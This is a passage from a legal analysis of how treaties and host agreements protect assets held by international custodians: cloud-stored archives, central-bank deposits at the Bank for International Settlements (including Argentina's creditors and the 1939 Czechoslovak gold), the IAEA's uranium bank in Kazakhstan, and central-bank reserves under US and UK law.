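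Lord Mance also left open a possible exception for extraordinary circumstances involving state security. His example was the case of Fred Rose, whom a Canadian court convicted in 1946 of passing secrets to the Soviet embassy. The court relied on documents that a defector had taken from the embassy's files. Lord Mance called the decision controversial and did not need to follow it, but a host state could cite it.

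All three rulings concern what a court may demand or receive as evidence. That protection does little for a depositor whose data are valuable because someone can use them, since a thief can do so without going to court. Lord Mance did approve a wider duty, described by Eileen Denza, an authority on diplomatic law. If stolen archives come into the host state's hands, it must return them at once and may not use them for any purpose. But an organization would struggle to enforce this duty if the host had secretly kept a copy.

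### When a company runs the servers

Many organizations now rent storage and software from cloud companies. An organization in Vienna, for example, might store its files with an American company that keeps them in a data centre in Ireland.

The organization still owns the data, and Austria has agreed to treat its archives as inviolable. If British judges' reasoning is a guide, the files remain part of the archive as long as the organization's staff control access to them. The organization therefore need not lose its rights by moving its own data to the cloud. Legal protection for a depositor's data is less certain if the treaty covers only what the organization owns or "holds", because the cloud company now has physical possession. The organization would have to argue that controlling access to the data amounts to holding them.

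A cloud company that stores an international organization's files has no immunity of its own. Irish police with a warrant, for example, can enter its data centre in Ireland as they could enter any other business. If Ireland has joined a treaty that protects the organization, the police must leave the organization's files alone. But they may not know which disks contain those files, since cloud companies usually spread many customers' data across shared machines.

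The United States can obtain the same files without going to Ireland. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must comply with a valid order for data in its possession, custody or control, even if it stores the data abroad. A court can sometimes also forbid the provider to tell its customer about the order. An organization that does not know about an order cannot plead immunity from it, and the provider may have little reason to do so on its behalf.

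Whether the order is lawful depends on the United States' treaty obligations. It has joined the General Convention, so it owes the UN the same protection for archives as any other party, but it owes nothing under an agreement between Austria and a new custodian. Any state with authority over the supplier could issue such an order, and a headquarters agreement binds only the host state.

A state can also order a company to withhold data. Sanctions may forbid the company to serve a named customer, and officials of the International Criminal Court have lost access to some American services this way. An organization cut off like this cannot reach its own records, even though nobody has entered a building, copied a file or taken ownership of anything. The closest provision in the General Convention is section 3's ban on "any other form of interference" with UN property. The UN would have to argue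 that this ban covers the loss of a commercial service, much as it must for the water and electricity supplies to UNRWA.

### Attempts to solve the cloud problem

The most direct solution is for the organization to run its own servers in a country that has agreed to protect them. In 2022 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which keeps sensitive records about detainees, missing people and separated families, set up a delegation for cyberspace in Luxembourg under an agreement with the government. The delegation researches and tests ways to keep humanitarian data secure and under the ICRC's control. Luxembourg had agreed in 2017 to host Estonia's "data embassy", a data centre that holds backup copies of Estonian government records and has protection similar to an embassy's.

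If an organization runs its own machines, a foreign court cannot obtain its data by ordering a cloud company to hand it over. The organization may still depend on foreign firms for software updates and spare parts, and Luxembourg cannot exempt those firms from their own countries' laws. The ICRC's delegation there has been used mainly for research and testing, so it offers little evidence of how well such a site would withstand a government determined to get its data.

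Organizations that stay with a cloud company can write protections into the contract. In a typical clause, the company acknowledges that the data are inviolable, refers any government demand to the organization, and notifies it of the demand unless the law forbids this. This gives the organization a chance to plead its immunity before the company hands over any data. The European Commission strengthened its contract with Microsoft after the EU's data protection supervisor found in March 2024 that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke EU rules, partly because of weak safeguards for data sent outside Europe. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025.

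A contract cannot override a statute. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a senior lawyer at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened.

Encryption depends less on the company's promises. If the organization encrypts its files before uploading them and keeps the keys on its own premises, a company that obeys an order can hand over only scrambled data. This works well for backups and for records that staff seldom open. If the company's computers must search or edit the files, they usually have to decrypt them first, which exposes the contents to the company, at least briefly. In some systems, the customer stores the keys but sends them to the cloud whenever the software needs them, which protects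 much less against a company acting under orders. Special processors can shield data while a program is using it, but the organization must then trust the processor's manufacturer.

Encryption does not stop a company from cutting off access, so the organization needs a second copy of its data, under its own control or with a supplier from a different country, and staff who have practised working from that copy.

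## Deposits at the Bank for International Settlements

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel takes deposits of money and gold from central banks. Unlike the General Convention, its treaties expressly protect property it holds for others. Swiss courts have applied these treaties against creditors who held valid judgments for about $1 billion.

Governments set up the bank in 1930 to handle the reparations Germany owed after the First World War. The reparations ended two years later, and the bank went on serving central banks. Its owners are now 63 central banks, whose countries account for about 95% of world output.

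The bank's legal form is unusual for an international organization. It is a company limited by shares, it appears in Basel's commercial register, and its members are central banks rather than states. An arbitral tribunal nevertheless ruled in 2002 that it is an international organization (Anne Peters, *Die funktionale Immunität internationaler Organisationen und die Rechtsweggarantie*, 2011). The tribunal relied on the bank's origin in a treaty and on the public character of its work.

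### Four layers of protection

The first layer of protection is a convention that Switzerland signed at The Hague in January 1930 with Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. Switzerland promised to give the bank a charter with the force of law, and not to repeal, amend or add to that charter without the other governments' agreement. The convention was to last 15 years, but in June 1930 the parties extended it for as long as the bank exists. It gives depositors more assurance than an ordinary Swiss statute, which a later parliament could repeal. The other governments can take a dispute with Switzerland over the convention to an arbitral tribunal.

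Paragraph 10 of the charter protects the bank, its property and "all deposits and other funds entrusted to it" from expropriation, requisition, seizure, confiscation, limits on moving gold or currency across the border, and similar measures. The protection applies "in time of peace and in time of war", which matters because a government at war is more likely to requisition gold or block its export. The charter binds only Switzerland, but a similar clause in the reparations agreement with Germany, signed the same day, covered deposits in the states that joined it.

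Governments soon found this wording too vague. In 1936 sixteen of them, including Switzerland and the United Kingdom, agreed on the Brussels Protocol. They acknowledged in its preamble that the earlier clauses expressed their intention "only imperfectly". Under the protocol, the immunity covers coin, gold, silver and other metals, precious objects, securities, and any other object that banks customarily accept for deposit. It also covers property that another institution holds for the BIS. A customer's gold that the BIS keeps at the Bank of England, for example, has the same immunity as gold in Basel.

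The protocol binds only the states that joined, and the United States was not among the sixteen. It also ties the immunity to banking practice, so someone who wanted to deposit computer files would have to show that banks ordinarily accept them.

The headquarters agreement of 1987 makes the bank's premises inviolable, lets the bank receive, hold and transfer money and gold without restriction, and expressly rules out attachment under Swiss law. Either side can withdraw on two years' notice, but under Article 30 the agreement leaves the older immunities as they were. If Switzerland withdrew, it would therefore still owe depositors the protection of the bank's charter, which it cannot change on its own.

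The same article also helps protect deposits from the agreement's national security clause, which resembles the one in the bank's British agreement. The clause overrides only what is "in this Agreement" and does not mention the charter. Switzerland might read the clause more broadly in a crisis, but as written it does not excuse seizing deposits, which paragraph 10 of the charter prohibits.

The bank's statutes also make deposits immune, and the charter gives the statutes priority over any inconsistent Swiss law, present or future. But the bank can weaken the immunity provision in its statutes without Switzerland's approval. Two-thirds of the board can propose an amendment, and a majority of the general meeting, where the member central banks vote, can adopt it.

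### The bank's assets and its customers' deposits

Article 4 of the headquarters agreement gives the BIS's own assets less protection than its customers' deposits. Article 4(1)(b) allows a contractual counterparty to sue the BIS over a banking or financial transaction, unless the contract provides for arbitration. For example, a commercial bank could sue if it claimed that the BIS had never paid for currency it bought from the bank. If the commercial bank won a final judgment, Article 4(3) would let it enforce that judgment against the BIS's own assets. The same is true of someone who wins a case in which the BIS formally waived its immunity, or a claim for damage caused by a BIS vehicle.

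None of these creditors can take a deposit to satisfy the judgment. Under Article 4(4), nobody may seize, attach or freeze deposits "without the express prior agreement of the Bank", wherever they are and whoever holds them, and there is no exception for final judgments. The article also protects "all claims against the Bank". A central bank that deposits dollars usually has a right to repayment rather than ownership of particular banknotes, and without this wording a creditor might have tried to attach that right.

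The difference makes commercial sense because banks would hesitate to trade with an institution they could not sue, as would central banks to deposit reserves that someone else's creditor could seize.

Under Article 4(4), the bank decides whether to consent and does not have to ask the depositor first. A depositor that wants a veto would need to negotiate one in its contract. Otherwise it could rely only on its own state immunity.

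### Argentina's creditors

Argentina's financial system collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and the government stopped paying its bondholders. Two investment funds from the Cayman Islands, NML Capital and EM Limited, later won judgments against Argentina in New York for $284 million and $724 million, plus interest.

From the autumn of 2005, Argentina's central bank moved more than $2 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to the BIS. A *Cases of the Day* post on the law blog Letters Blogatory reports that the transfers were partly meant to support the peso and were also "a preventive measure against possible wrongful attachment efforts" by Argentina's creditors. When the creditors froze the central bank's New York account, it contained only $105 million, which an American appeals court later held to be immune as well.

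The funds then pursued the money to Basel, where a judge issued two orders on 5 November 2009 attaching whatever the BIS held in the name of Argentina or its central bank. The local debt-collection office told the BIS not to pay any of it out. The BIS wrote to the office and its supervisory authority, rather than filing an objection with the judge, and argued that the headquarters agreement protected the deposits. The Swiss foreign ministry wrote in support. In April 2010 the supervisory authority declared both orders void.

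The funds appealed, and in July the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2010) ruled against them. Starting from the text, the court held that because the BIS had never agreed to the attachment, the judge had no power to order it and the office had no power to carry it out. The court also held that the BIS did not have to defend its immunity before the judge who had issued the orders.

The funds argued that the immunity covered only what the bank's functions required, which did not include sheltering Argentina's money. They cited earlier Swiss cases in which creditors had collected part of the salaries that organizations owed their employees. The court replied that those organizations had not objected, and that freezing billions in reserves was very different from deducting money from a salary. The bank's statutes list accepting deposits from central banks among its purposes, and a freeze would affect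 the core of its work.

The court also said that international organizations have immunity for everything they do, because all their acts must serve their purpose. Peters agrees with the result but calls this view of immunity outdated. She argues that an organization can exceed its powers, and that it would be perverse to give it immunity when it does. She would ask what the organization was trying to achieve and whether that aim was directly connected to its purposes. She accepts that her test is less predictable.

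The two approaches give the same result for central-bank deposits at the BIS, but could give different results for an organization that stored something unrelated to its mandate. Peters's test fits the principle of functional necessity better, but the court's approach gives depositors more certainty because they would not have to wait for a judge to decide whether their deposit served the organization's purposes.

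### Access to justice

The funds also argued that the result denied them the access to a court that Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. The Swiss judges accepted that the article applied. They considered *Waite and Kennedy v Germany*, a 1999 decision in which the European Court of Human Rights said that the availability of a reasonable alternative matters when an organization's immunity blocks a claim.

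The funds had no contract with the BIS, so they could not sue under Article 4(1)(b), and no independent body would review the bank's refusal to consent. They could only ask the Swiss government to challenge that refusal. The court nevertheless found the restriction proportionate. It reasoned that the BIS could no longer work reliably as a payment centre for central banks if Swiss judges and debt collectors could decide whether a central bank had good monetary reasons for a deposit.

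In October 2010 the funds asked the foreign ministry to find that Argentina and the BIS were abusing the bank's immunity, and to press the bank to consent to the attachment. The ministry refused in December. The funds challenged the refusal, but the Swiss Federal Supreme Court (2011) declined in November 2011 to hear the case. The headquarters agreement requires Switzerland and the bank to cooperate to prevent abuse of immunity, but the court held that the government has complete discretion over whether to intervene with the bank. Because nobody had a right to such an intervention, Article 6 did not entitle the funds to have a judge review the refusal. The funds had already been heard in court on the attachment itself.

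The funds could then appeal only to the Swiss Federal Council, the country's cabinet, which rejected the appeal on 17 October 2012. The foreign minister took no part in the decision.

### A refuge from valid judgments

The funds complained to the Federal Council that the BIS had become a refuge for a debtor that refused to obey the courts. They said Argentina had concentrated its reserves there to escape final judgments, and that the bank must have known why and was earning money from the deposits. They accepted that the BIS could ordinarily take deposits from central banks, but argued that the size of these deposits and the motive for them made the case exceptional, so a finding of abuse would not alarm other customers.

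The Federal Council defined abuse as an act that goes beyond the purpose of the immunity. It did not find sufficient evidence that the BIS had departed from its statutes by accepting the money. It also said that the Swiss authorities could not judge Argentina's conduct without a binding court decision or a resolution by an international organization that Switzerland recognized. The council added that a 2004 UN convention, which Switzerland had ratified, gives central banks' property special protection from seizure.

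The funds had also asked for a way to settle the dispute. The headquarters agreement requires the BIS to provide a way to settle private disputes in which it has immunity, but the council held that the private dispute was between the funds and Argentina. It also refused to start arbitration with the BIS, because the government and the bank agreed on what the treaty meant.

The refuge objection is strong on the facts. Argentina's central bank wanted to keep its reserves away from creditors, and the transfers achieved this. But a rule that depended on motive would be hard to confine to Argentina. A government in financial trouble always has creditors, and its central bank may have both monetary and defensive reasons for moving its reserves. Judges would have to examine those reasons, so depositors could not know in advance whether their money was safe, and the central banks that most needed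 the protection would worry most.

The objection about access to justice is harder to answer. In 2010 the court told the funds that their only recourse was to the Swiss government, and in 2011 it held that the government owed them nothing. The government had supported the bank from the start, so it had no dispute with the bank to take to arbitration. No independent body ever decided whether Argentina had abused the bank's immunity. An arbitral panel open to outside creditors could have decided this without giving national courts power over the deposits. The founders of a new custodian could create such a panel, though depositors would lose some certainty.

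### The Czechoslovak gold

The treaties protect deposits from the host and from creditors, but they do not specify what the bank should do when an enemy controls the depositor. In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague. Days later the Czechoslovak National Bank ordered the BIS to transfer gold from a BIS account at the Bank of England to the account of the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order. In its account of its own history, the BIS acknowledges that the order later turned out to have been given under duress.

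The order was ordinary in form. The BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* describes transfers between central banks' gold accounts as part of the bank's normal business. The Reichsbank was also a customer, and its governor sat on the BIS board.

Quinn (2013), reporting on Bank of England records for the *Guardian*, puts the gold's value at £5.6 million. About £4 million of it went to banks in Belgium and the Netherlands, and London buyers took the rest. The historian David Blaazer, quoted by the gold dealer BullionVault (2018), notes that newspapers at the time asked how this could happen when the British government had already moved to block Czech assets.

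The BIS's immunity may have made the loss harder to prevent. The account was in the BIS's name, and the Brussels Protocol protected gold that another institution held for the BIS from restrictive measures. A British order stopping the transfer would therefore have been hard to reconcile with the protocol's text, even if Britain meant to save the gold for its owner.

Czechoslovakia lost a total of more than 45 tons of gold in 1939 and 1940. Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold* describes how the Allied commission that returned looted gold recognized the country's claim to a share after talks from 1947 to 1952. Pressure from the United States then blocked the return, and the gold arrived only in 1982.

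The BIS also saved gold by promptly obeying depositors' orders. Between June 1938 and June 1940 it shipped more than 140 tonnes from Europe to New York, mostly for European central banks. If it had questioned every order, it might have moved less of the gold in time.

In December 1939 the BIS told its members that it would avoid business that favoured one side in the war. This policy might not have protected Czechoslovakia, which Germany had occupied before the war began. A deposit contract could deal with duress more directly by requiring a second approval from officials stationed abroad, or by suspending all orders if foreign troops occupied the depositor's capital. But each safeguard would also give someone the power to delay a genuine order.

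Immunity can protect stolen property too. During the war the Reichsbank paid the BIS interest on its German investments, largely in gold. About 3.7 tonnes of this gold had come from the central banks of Belgium and the Netherlands, and the Prussian mint had recast it to hide its origin. The BIS returned that amount to the Allied commission in 1948. Because the charter protected the bank's property from seizure, the owners depended heavily on its cooperation to recover the gold.

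### Russia's suspension

In 1939 the BIS carried out an order that its customer had not freely given. On 10 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it announced that it had suspended the Russian central bank's access to all its services and meetings. The National Bank of Ukraine notes in *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank's Access to BIS Services* that it had asked for the suspension.

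A spokeswoman said the BIS was following international sanctions "as applicable" and would not help anyone circumvent them, according to Al Arabiya's *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia* (2022). Her wording did not specify which sanctions the bank considered binding on it. Before the announcement, economists had been unsure whether the sanctions would apply to Russia's accounts there, according to RegTech Africa's *Russia suspended from Bank for International Settlements*.

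The immunity did not help the Russian central bank, because the BIS itself had suspended the bank's access. Neither the charter nor the headquarters agreement requires the BIS always to carry out a depositor's instructions. A suspension does not transfer ownership, but a central bank that cannot withdraw or move its reserves cannot use them in a crisis.

The bank's statutes suggest one reason it might side with the governments imposing sanctions. Article 19 requires the BIS to give the central bank concerned a chance to object before carrying out a financial operation in a given market or currency, and the BIS cannot proceed if that central bank disapproves. The BIS can withdraw funds from a market without fresh consent if nobody objected when it brought them in. But because it deals in dollars and euros, it still has good reason to maintain friendly relations with the authorities that issue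 them.

Unlike Argentina's creditors, the Russian central bank could sue the BIS over its deposits as a contractual counterparty under Article 4(1)(b), or go to arbitration if its contract required that. If it won in court, it could enforce the judgment against the BIS's own assets. The judges would first have to decide whether the sanctions excused the BIS, and the Russian central bank probably could not get the money until they did.

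A future depositor could ask for a contract that lists the only grounds for suspension and specifies where its property must go if the custodian stops serving it. The custodian might refuse, especially if it depended on the states most likely to demand a suspension. Argentina's reserves were safe in 2010 partly because the BIS, for its own reasons, also wanted to protect them. The bank told the funds' lawyer that consenting to the attachment would damage its role as a bank for central banks.

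## The IAEA's uranium bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA keeps about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in a guarded store in eastern Kazakhstan, for member states that cannot get reactor fuel any other way. The IAEA bought this uranium and owns all of it, whereas the BIS holds deposits that belong to central banks. A member state can ask to buy some of the uranium in an emergency.

Most power reactors need uranium that has been enriched to raise its share of the isotope uranium-235 from 0.7% to between 3% and 5%. An enrichment plant can also make the much richer uranium that bombs require, so governments trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons want as few such plants as possible. A country without one has to buy enriched uranium from abroad, and its supplier might cut it off for political reasons. The White House's *International Atomic Energy Agency Low Enriched Uranium Bank*, a fact sheet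 from 2016, presents the bank as an alternative to building a national enrichment plant.

### Origin, site and stock

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, proposed the bank and put up the first $50 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 32*. Later donors included the United States, the European Union, Kuwait, Norway and the United Arab Emirates. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Kazakhstan agree to create nuclear fuel bank* put the total at $150 million in 2015, which planners then expected to cover the first ten years of operation. The IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors authorized the bank in December 2010, and Kazakhstan offered to host it in July 2011.

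The store stands on the grounds of the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk (Oskemen in Kazakh). Kazatomprom, the state uranium company, controls the plant. Ulba had handled nuclear material since Soviet times, not always securely. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of the plant because both governments feared someone might steal it.

Kazakhstan and the IAEA signed the host agreement on 27 August 2015. Kazakhstan's parliament ratified it in December 2016, and it came into force on 31 January 2017. The store opened in August 2017, still empty, and Kazakhstan's president gave the IAEA's Director General a symbolic key. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, describes the store as an 880-square-metre steel building with a control room for monitoring radiation.

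The IAEA signed purchase contracts with Kazatomprom and the French company Orano in November 2018, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2018) reported. Orano's uranium arrived in October 2019. Kazatomprom's followed on 10 December, and the bank became operational the same day.

The stock is uranium hexafluoride, a compound that is solid at room temperature, enriched to at most 4.95% and stored in 60 steel cylinders. It could supply one large reactor for roughly three years once a factory has turned it into fuel rods. The bank does not make fuel rods, so a state that had lost both its uranium supplier and its fuel fabricator would still need to find a new fabricator.

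### What the host agreement protects

Under the host agreement, which the IAEA published in French as *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017), the IAEA owns the uranium and has legal possession and control of it. Kazakhstan provides the building for the IAEA's exclusive use and charges one euro a year for storage. It also pays for electricity, heating and local staff, while the IAEA pays for the uranium and for shipping it in and out.

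IAEA property has immunity from legal process and from search, requisition, confiscation and expropriation, wherever it is and whoever holds it. The immunity therefore covers the uranium cylinders in Ulba's physical care. If Ulba went bankrupt, its creditors could not take the uranium, and Kazakhstan would have to make sure that somebody else carried out the plant's duties.

The agreement makes the uranium and the bank inviolable, but it allows access without the Director General's consent for three purposes. Kazakh regulators may carry out inspections, Ulba's staff may do their contracted work, and the authorities may respond to an actual or threatened emergency or danger that requires prompt action. Ulba must record every such visit and report it to the IAEA.

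A store of hazardous material needs exceptions like these. Uranium hexafluoride gives off toxic gas if it leaks into moist air, and firefighters should not have to wait for the IAEA's permission to enter. But the emergency exception is broad: it covers threats as well as actual dangers, does not limit officials to saving life and property, and does not specify who decides whether a threat exists. In practice Kazakhstan would decide first, because its officials would be at the site.

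The agreement has no general national security clause like those in the BIS's agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom. If Kazakhstan suspects the IAEA of abusing an immunity, it must consult the agency and, if that fails, go to arbitration. Even after a finding of abuse, Kazakhstan can withdraw the immunity only from the person concerned, and only in a way that does not hinder the IAEA's main work.

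### Guards, safety rules and liability

Kazakhstan's police and other authorities must protect the store and keep order around it. According to the IAEA, Ulba, as operator, has "prime responsibility" for safety and security. The IAEA can enter at any time, subject to safety and security rules, although Kazakhstan may send an escort. It can also fit its own locks and seals and install equipment to watch for theft, sabotage or seizure by force. The IAEA would learn of a problem quickly from its cameras and seals, but it has no guards of its own to intervene.

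Kazakh law applies at the store except where the agreement provides otherwise, and Kazakh authorities are responsible for safety and security. The agreement does not let the IAEA make regulations that override Kazakh law, a power it has over Austrian law at its headquarters in Vienna. In return, Kazakhstan must apply the IAEA's main safety and security standards, including later revisions, and amend its own laws if necessary. The IAEA therefore influences the rules that Kazakhstan enforces, and it may send missions to check compliance.

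If a nuclear accident at the store injured people or damaged property, Ulba, as the operator, would be liable without proof of fault under a 1997 protocol to the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage. Kazakhstan promised to keep applying the protocol's rules to the bank even if it left the protocol. For other kinds of harm, the IAEA and Kazakhstan are each responsible for their own acts, and Kazakhstan must also defend and compensate the IAEA if anyone sues the agency over something that Kazakh officials or Ulba did.

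Without these terms, a host might refuse to take dangerous material, or a custodian might refuse to store it. The terms also give Kazakhstan a legitimate reason to supervise the store closely. A host that must pay for an accident will want its own inspectors inside, and a custodian cannot easily ask it to accept that liability while denying them access.

### Moving uranium out of Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan may not obstruct or restrict movements of uranium that the bank needs, and its ordinary export bans do not apply to them. The IAEA must give Kazakhstan a list of the goods at least 90 days before a shipment, and details of the transport and border crossing at least 30 days before. Kazakhstan must complete the formalities as quickly as possible.

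The promise of free movement is subject to the article on nuclear safety and security. A regulator could therefore stop a shipment over a faulty cylinder or an inadequate security plan, and it might be hard to tell a genuine concern from a political one. The IAEA could take the dispute to three arbitrators, whose decision is final. But once one side has named its arbitrator, the other has six months to name its own, and the two arbitrators then have another six months to agree on a chair. Either party can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to fill a vacancy only after the relevant deadline has passed. Many reactors refuel every 12 to 24 months, so a buyer could run short before the arbitrators had met.

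When the IAEA sells uranium from the bank, it would do best to remain the owner until the uranium has left Kazakhstan. The agreement forbids the IAEA to sell or transfer imported property inside the country without Kazakhstan's consent, and the immunities it grants cover uranium that the IAEA owns or holds.

### Transit through Russia and China

Kazakhstan is landlocked, and Ust-Kamenogorsk is close to its borders with Russia and China. The host agreement binds neither neighbour. Without separate commitments from them to allow transit, the IAEA might be unable to deliver the uranium it owns.

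Russia signed its agreement first, in June 2015. The IAEA announced that Russia would "ensure the safe and secure transit" of uranium and equipment to and from the bank. According to the summary in *Agreement between the Government of the Russian Federation and the International Atomic*, an entry in the United Nations legislation database FAOLEX, the state nuclear corporation Rosatom is responsible for carrying out the agreement, which has no end date. In September 2018 the IAEA signed a transport contract with Tenex, a Rosatom company, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank*.

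China's agreement with the IAEA, signed in Beijing on 5 April 2017, is more detailed. China must ensure safe passage, provide physical protection at least as strong as the IAEA recommends, and allow no one to interfere with the cargo or remove the IAEA's seals. It must also make the necessary arrangements promptly and exempt the cargo from import and export restrictions and from customs duties.

Several other terms weaken these promises. The Director General must give three months' notice of each shipment, and the shipper needs approval from China's nuclear safety regulator and other authorities. Only a company chosen by the Chinese government can arrange the transit, and the IAEA pays for it. The two sides must settle any dispute by consultation, so the IAEA could not take China to arbitration under the agreement if a regulator withheld approval. Either side can end the agreement at any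 time on two years' notice. China was also not a party to any nuclear liability convention when it signed, so claims from an accident during transit would depend on whatever law applied at the time.

The Chinese text defines the uranium it covers as uranium that the IAEA owns. A buyer that became the owner at the Kazakh border might lose the agreement's protection just as the train entered China. The IAEA should therefore keep ownership until the cargo has also left China.

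Having two routes is still an advantage, because the bank would lose its arranged exits only if Russia and China both refused transit. That could happen if the buyer was on bad terms with both. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, so it may well be the supplier whose refusal sends a state to the bank, and that state would then depend on China for transit. Kazatomprom has sent natural uranium west across the Caspian Sea, which avoids both countries, but neither transit agreement covers that route.

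### How a state would get uranium

An IAEA member state can ask the agency for enriched uranium only after it has tried and failed to buy it on the market, from another government or by any other means. Exceptional circumstances must also have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant by affecting the availability or transfer of uranium. A state that could buy uranium but objected to the price would not qualify.

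The state must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, under which the IAEA inspects all its nuclear material to check that none goes into weapons. TASS's *International Atomic Energy Agency selects Kazakhstan for storing uranium* notes that there must be no open issues about how the state carries out that agreement. India could not buy from the bank, because its safeguards cover only some of its facilities. Iran would also be ineligible, because the Board found it in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2025.

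The Director General decides whether a request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed, so governments on the Board cannot simply vote against a buyer they dislike. They may still have some influence through the safeguards condition, because a state cannot buy while the Board has an open question about its record, and a majority could keep that question open.

If the Director General approves the request, the buyer signs a supply agreement that limits the uranium to peaceful use under IAEA safeguards, and pays the market price in advance. The IAEA then gives Kazakhstan and the transit state the notice they require, so delivery would take at least three months unless those governments agreed to move faster. The IAEA regularly has the cylinders recertified for international transport to avoid further delay.

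The IAEA uses the buyer's payment to restock the bank. This should work if one state has lost its supplier while the rest of the market functions normally. In a worldwide shortage, the IAEA would have to look for replacement uranium in the same market that could not supply its customer, possibly at a higher price than the customer had paid. If a second state needed uranium before the IAEA could restock, the bank might be empty.

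### A promise that nobody has tested

As of October 2026, no state is known to have requested uranium from the bank. The Ulba plant said that nobody had done so since operations began in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

The bank is a reserve of last resort, meant mainly to make states feel secure enough to do without enrichment plants. Supporters can reasonably argue that it may achieve this without making a sale, but it is hard to name a country that gave up enrichment because of it. The United Arab Emirates, the best-known example of a state that renounced enrichment, did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the IAEA's Board had approved the bank. States can also turn to other reserves, including 120 tonnes that Russia keeps at Angarsk in Siberia and an American reserve announced in 2011.

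The war in Ukraine could have tested the bank but did not. From 2022 many countries tried to stop buying Russian nuclear fuel. They found other suppliers, drew on their own stocks or kept buying from Russia, and none had to use the bank. Neither transit state therefore had to decide whether to let the IAEA's uranium through to a government it opposed.

Kazakhstan has also had little reason to break its promises. It mines more uranium than any other country, and hosting the bank supports the reputation it earned by giving up the nuclear weapons it inherited from the Soviet Union. Uranium at 4.95% enrichment is an ordinary commercial product that Kazatomprom can buy abroad. If the bank held something that Kazakhstan badly wanted and could not get elsewhere, Ulba's guards would be protecting it from their own government.

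The first ten-year term of the host agreement ends in January 2027. It renews automatically for another ten years unless one side gave notice by January 2026. During a term, either side can withdraw unilaterally only if the other commits a serious breach, and it must give a year's notice. If Kazakhstan's breach forced the IAEA to move the uranium abroad, Kazakhstan would have to pay for the move, but the cylinders would still have to cross a neighbouring country or the Caspian. The IAEA could reduce this risk by keeping half the stock in a second country with a seaport, although it would have to pay for another store and negotiate with another host.

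## Central-bank assets held by ordinary custodians

Central banks keep far more of their reserves outside the BIS than in it. The custodian may be a commercial bank, another state's central bank, or a securities depository, which is a company that records who owns bonds and shares. None of these has its own immunity from a local court's order to freeze a customer's assets. The assets are safe from creditors only if their owner has immunity from execution under the law of the place where the custodian holds them.

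Because a bank owes its customer the money in an account, a court can order it to pay the customer's creditor instead. The bank may have to pay twice if it obeys an order that turns out to be invalid or ignores a valid one. Most banks will freeze the account and leave the customer and the creditor to settle the dispute in court. The BIS, by contrast, could plead its own immunity against Argentina's creditors.

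### The UN convention

The 2004 UN convention on state immunity is the fullest international statement of the rules. Under article 19, a court may enforce a judgment against a foreign state's property only if the state has expressly consented, has set the property aside to satisfy the claim, or uses it for commercial purposes in the country where the court sits. Article 21 lists property that courts may not treat as commercial, though a state can still consent to enforcement against it. The list includes embassy bank accounts, military property, cultural heritage and, in paragraph 1(c), "property of the central bank or other monetary authority of the State".

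The UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property had 25 of the 30 parties it needs to enter into force as of October 2025, according to Giroud and Vallélian's *Quick Answers on State Immunity*. Swiss courts nevertheless use it as evidence of customary law, and judges elsewhere have also cited it. These courts disagree on whether article 21 covers everything a central bank owns or only what it uses for central banking.

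### New York: "held for its own account"

American law protects the property of a foreign central bank "held for its own account" unless the bank or its government has explicitly waived the immunity. When Congress passed this rule in 1976, its committees feared that seizures would discourage foreign deposits and damage foreign relations. At the end of 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York held nearly $3 trillion for about 250 foreign central banks and monetary authorities, more than half of the world's official dollar reserves.

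NML Capital and EM Limited, the funds that lost in Basel, tested the rule before the Second Circuit in *NML Capital, Ltd. v. Banco Central de la República Argentina* (2011). They held unpaid judgments against Argentina for nearly $2.4 billion, and in 2010 a district judge let them attach the roughly $105 million in its central bank's New York account. He found that Argentina had used the central bank's reserves at will, notably to repay the International Monetary Fund early, and that the money was therefore in effect Argentina's own.

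The appeals court reversed him in July 2011. The statute does not make immunity depend on a central bank's independence, and most central banks were not independent in the 1970s, so Congress is unlikely to have meant to leave their reserves unprotected. The funds also argued that a central bank holds money for its own account only when the purpose is its own profit or advantage. The judges replied that nobody could separate the bank's advantage from the state's, since most of the bank's profits go to the government under Argentine law.

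The Second Circuit instead adopted a two-step test. The court presumes that money in an account in a central bank's name is immune. A creditor can rebut this presumption by showing specifically that the bank is not using the money for normal central-bank functions, but showing that the use is commercial is not enough. The $105 million clearly met this test because it came from Argentine banks' dollar reserves, purchases of dollars to manage the peso, and a currency rule for exporters.

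Argentina's bonds contained a broad waiver of immunity for the republic and its "revenues, assets or property". The court held that this did not cover the central bank's money because it did not mention the central bank. Future lenders can avoid this result by asking for a waiver that names the bank. Under the statute, the government can give that waiver without the bank's agreement, so a finance ministry desperate to borrow could waive the protection of the country's reserves.

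The immunity also took a long time to work. The district court approved an arrangement that kept about $100 million in the account from January 2006 until the appeals court ruled five and a half years later.

### London: everything a central bank owns

The British rule gives central banks wider protection. Section 13 of the State Immunity Act 1978 allows creditors to enforce judgments against state property in commercial use, but section 14(4) provides that a central bank's property "shall not be regarded" as in such use. A central bank can still consent in writing to enforcement.

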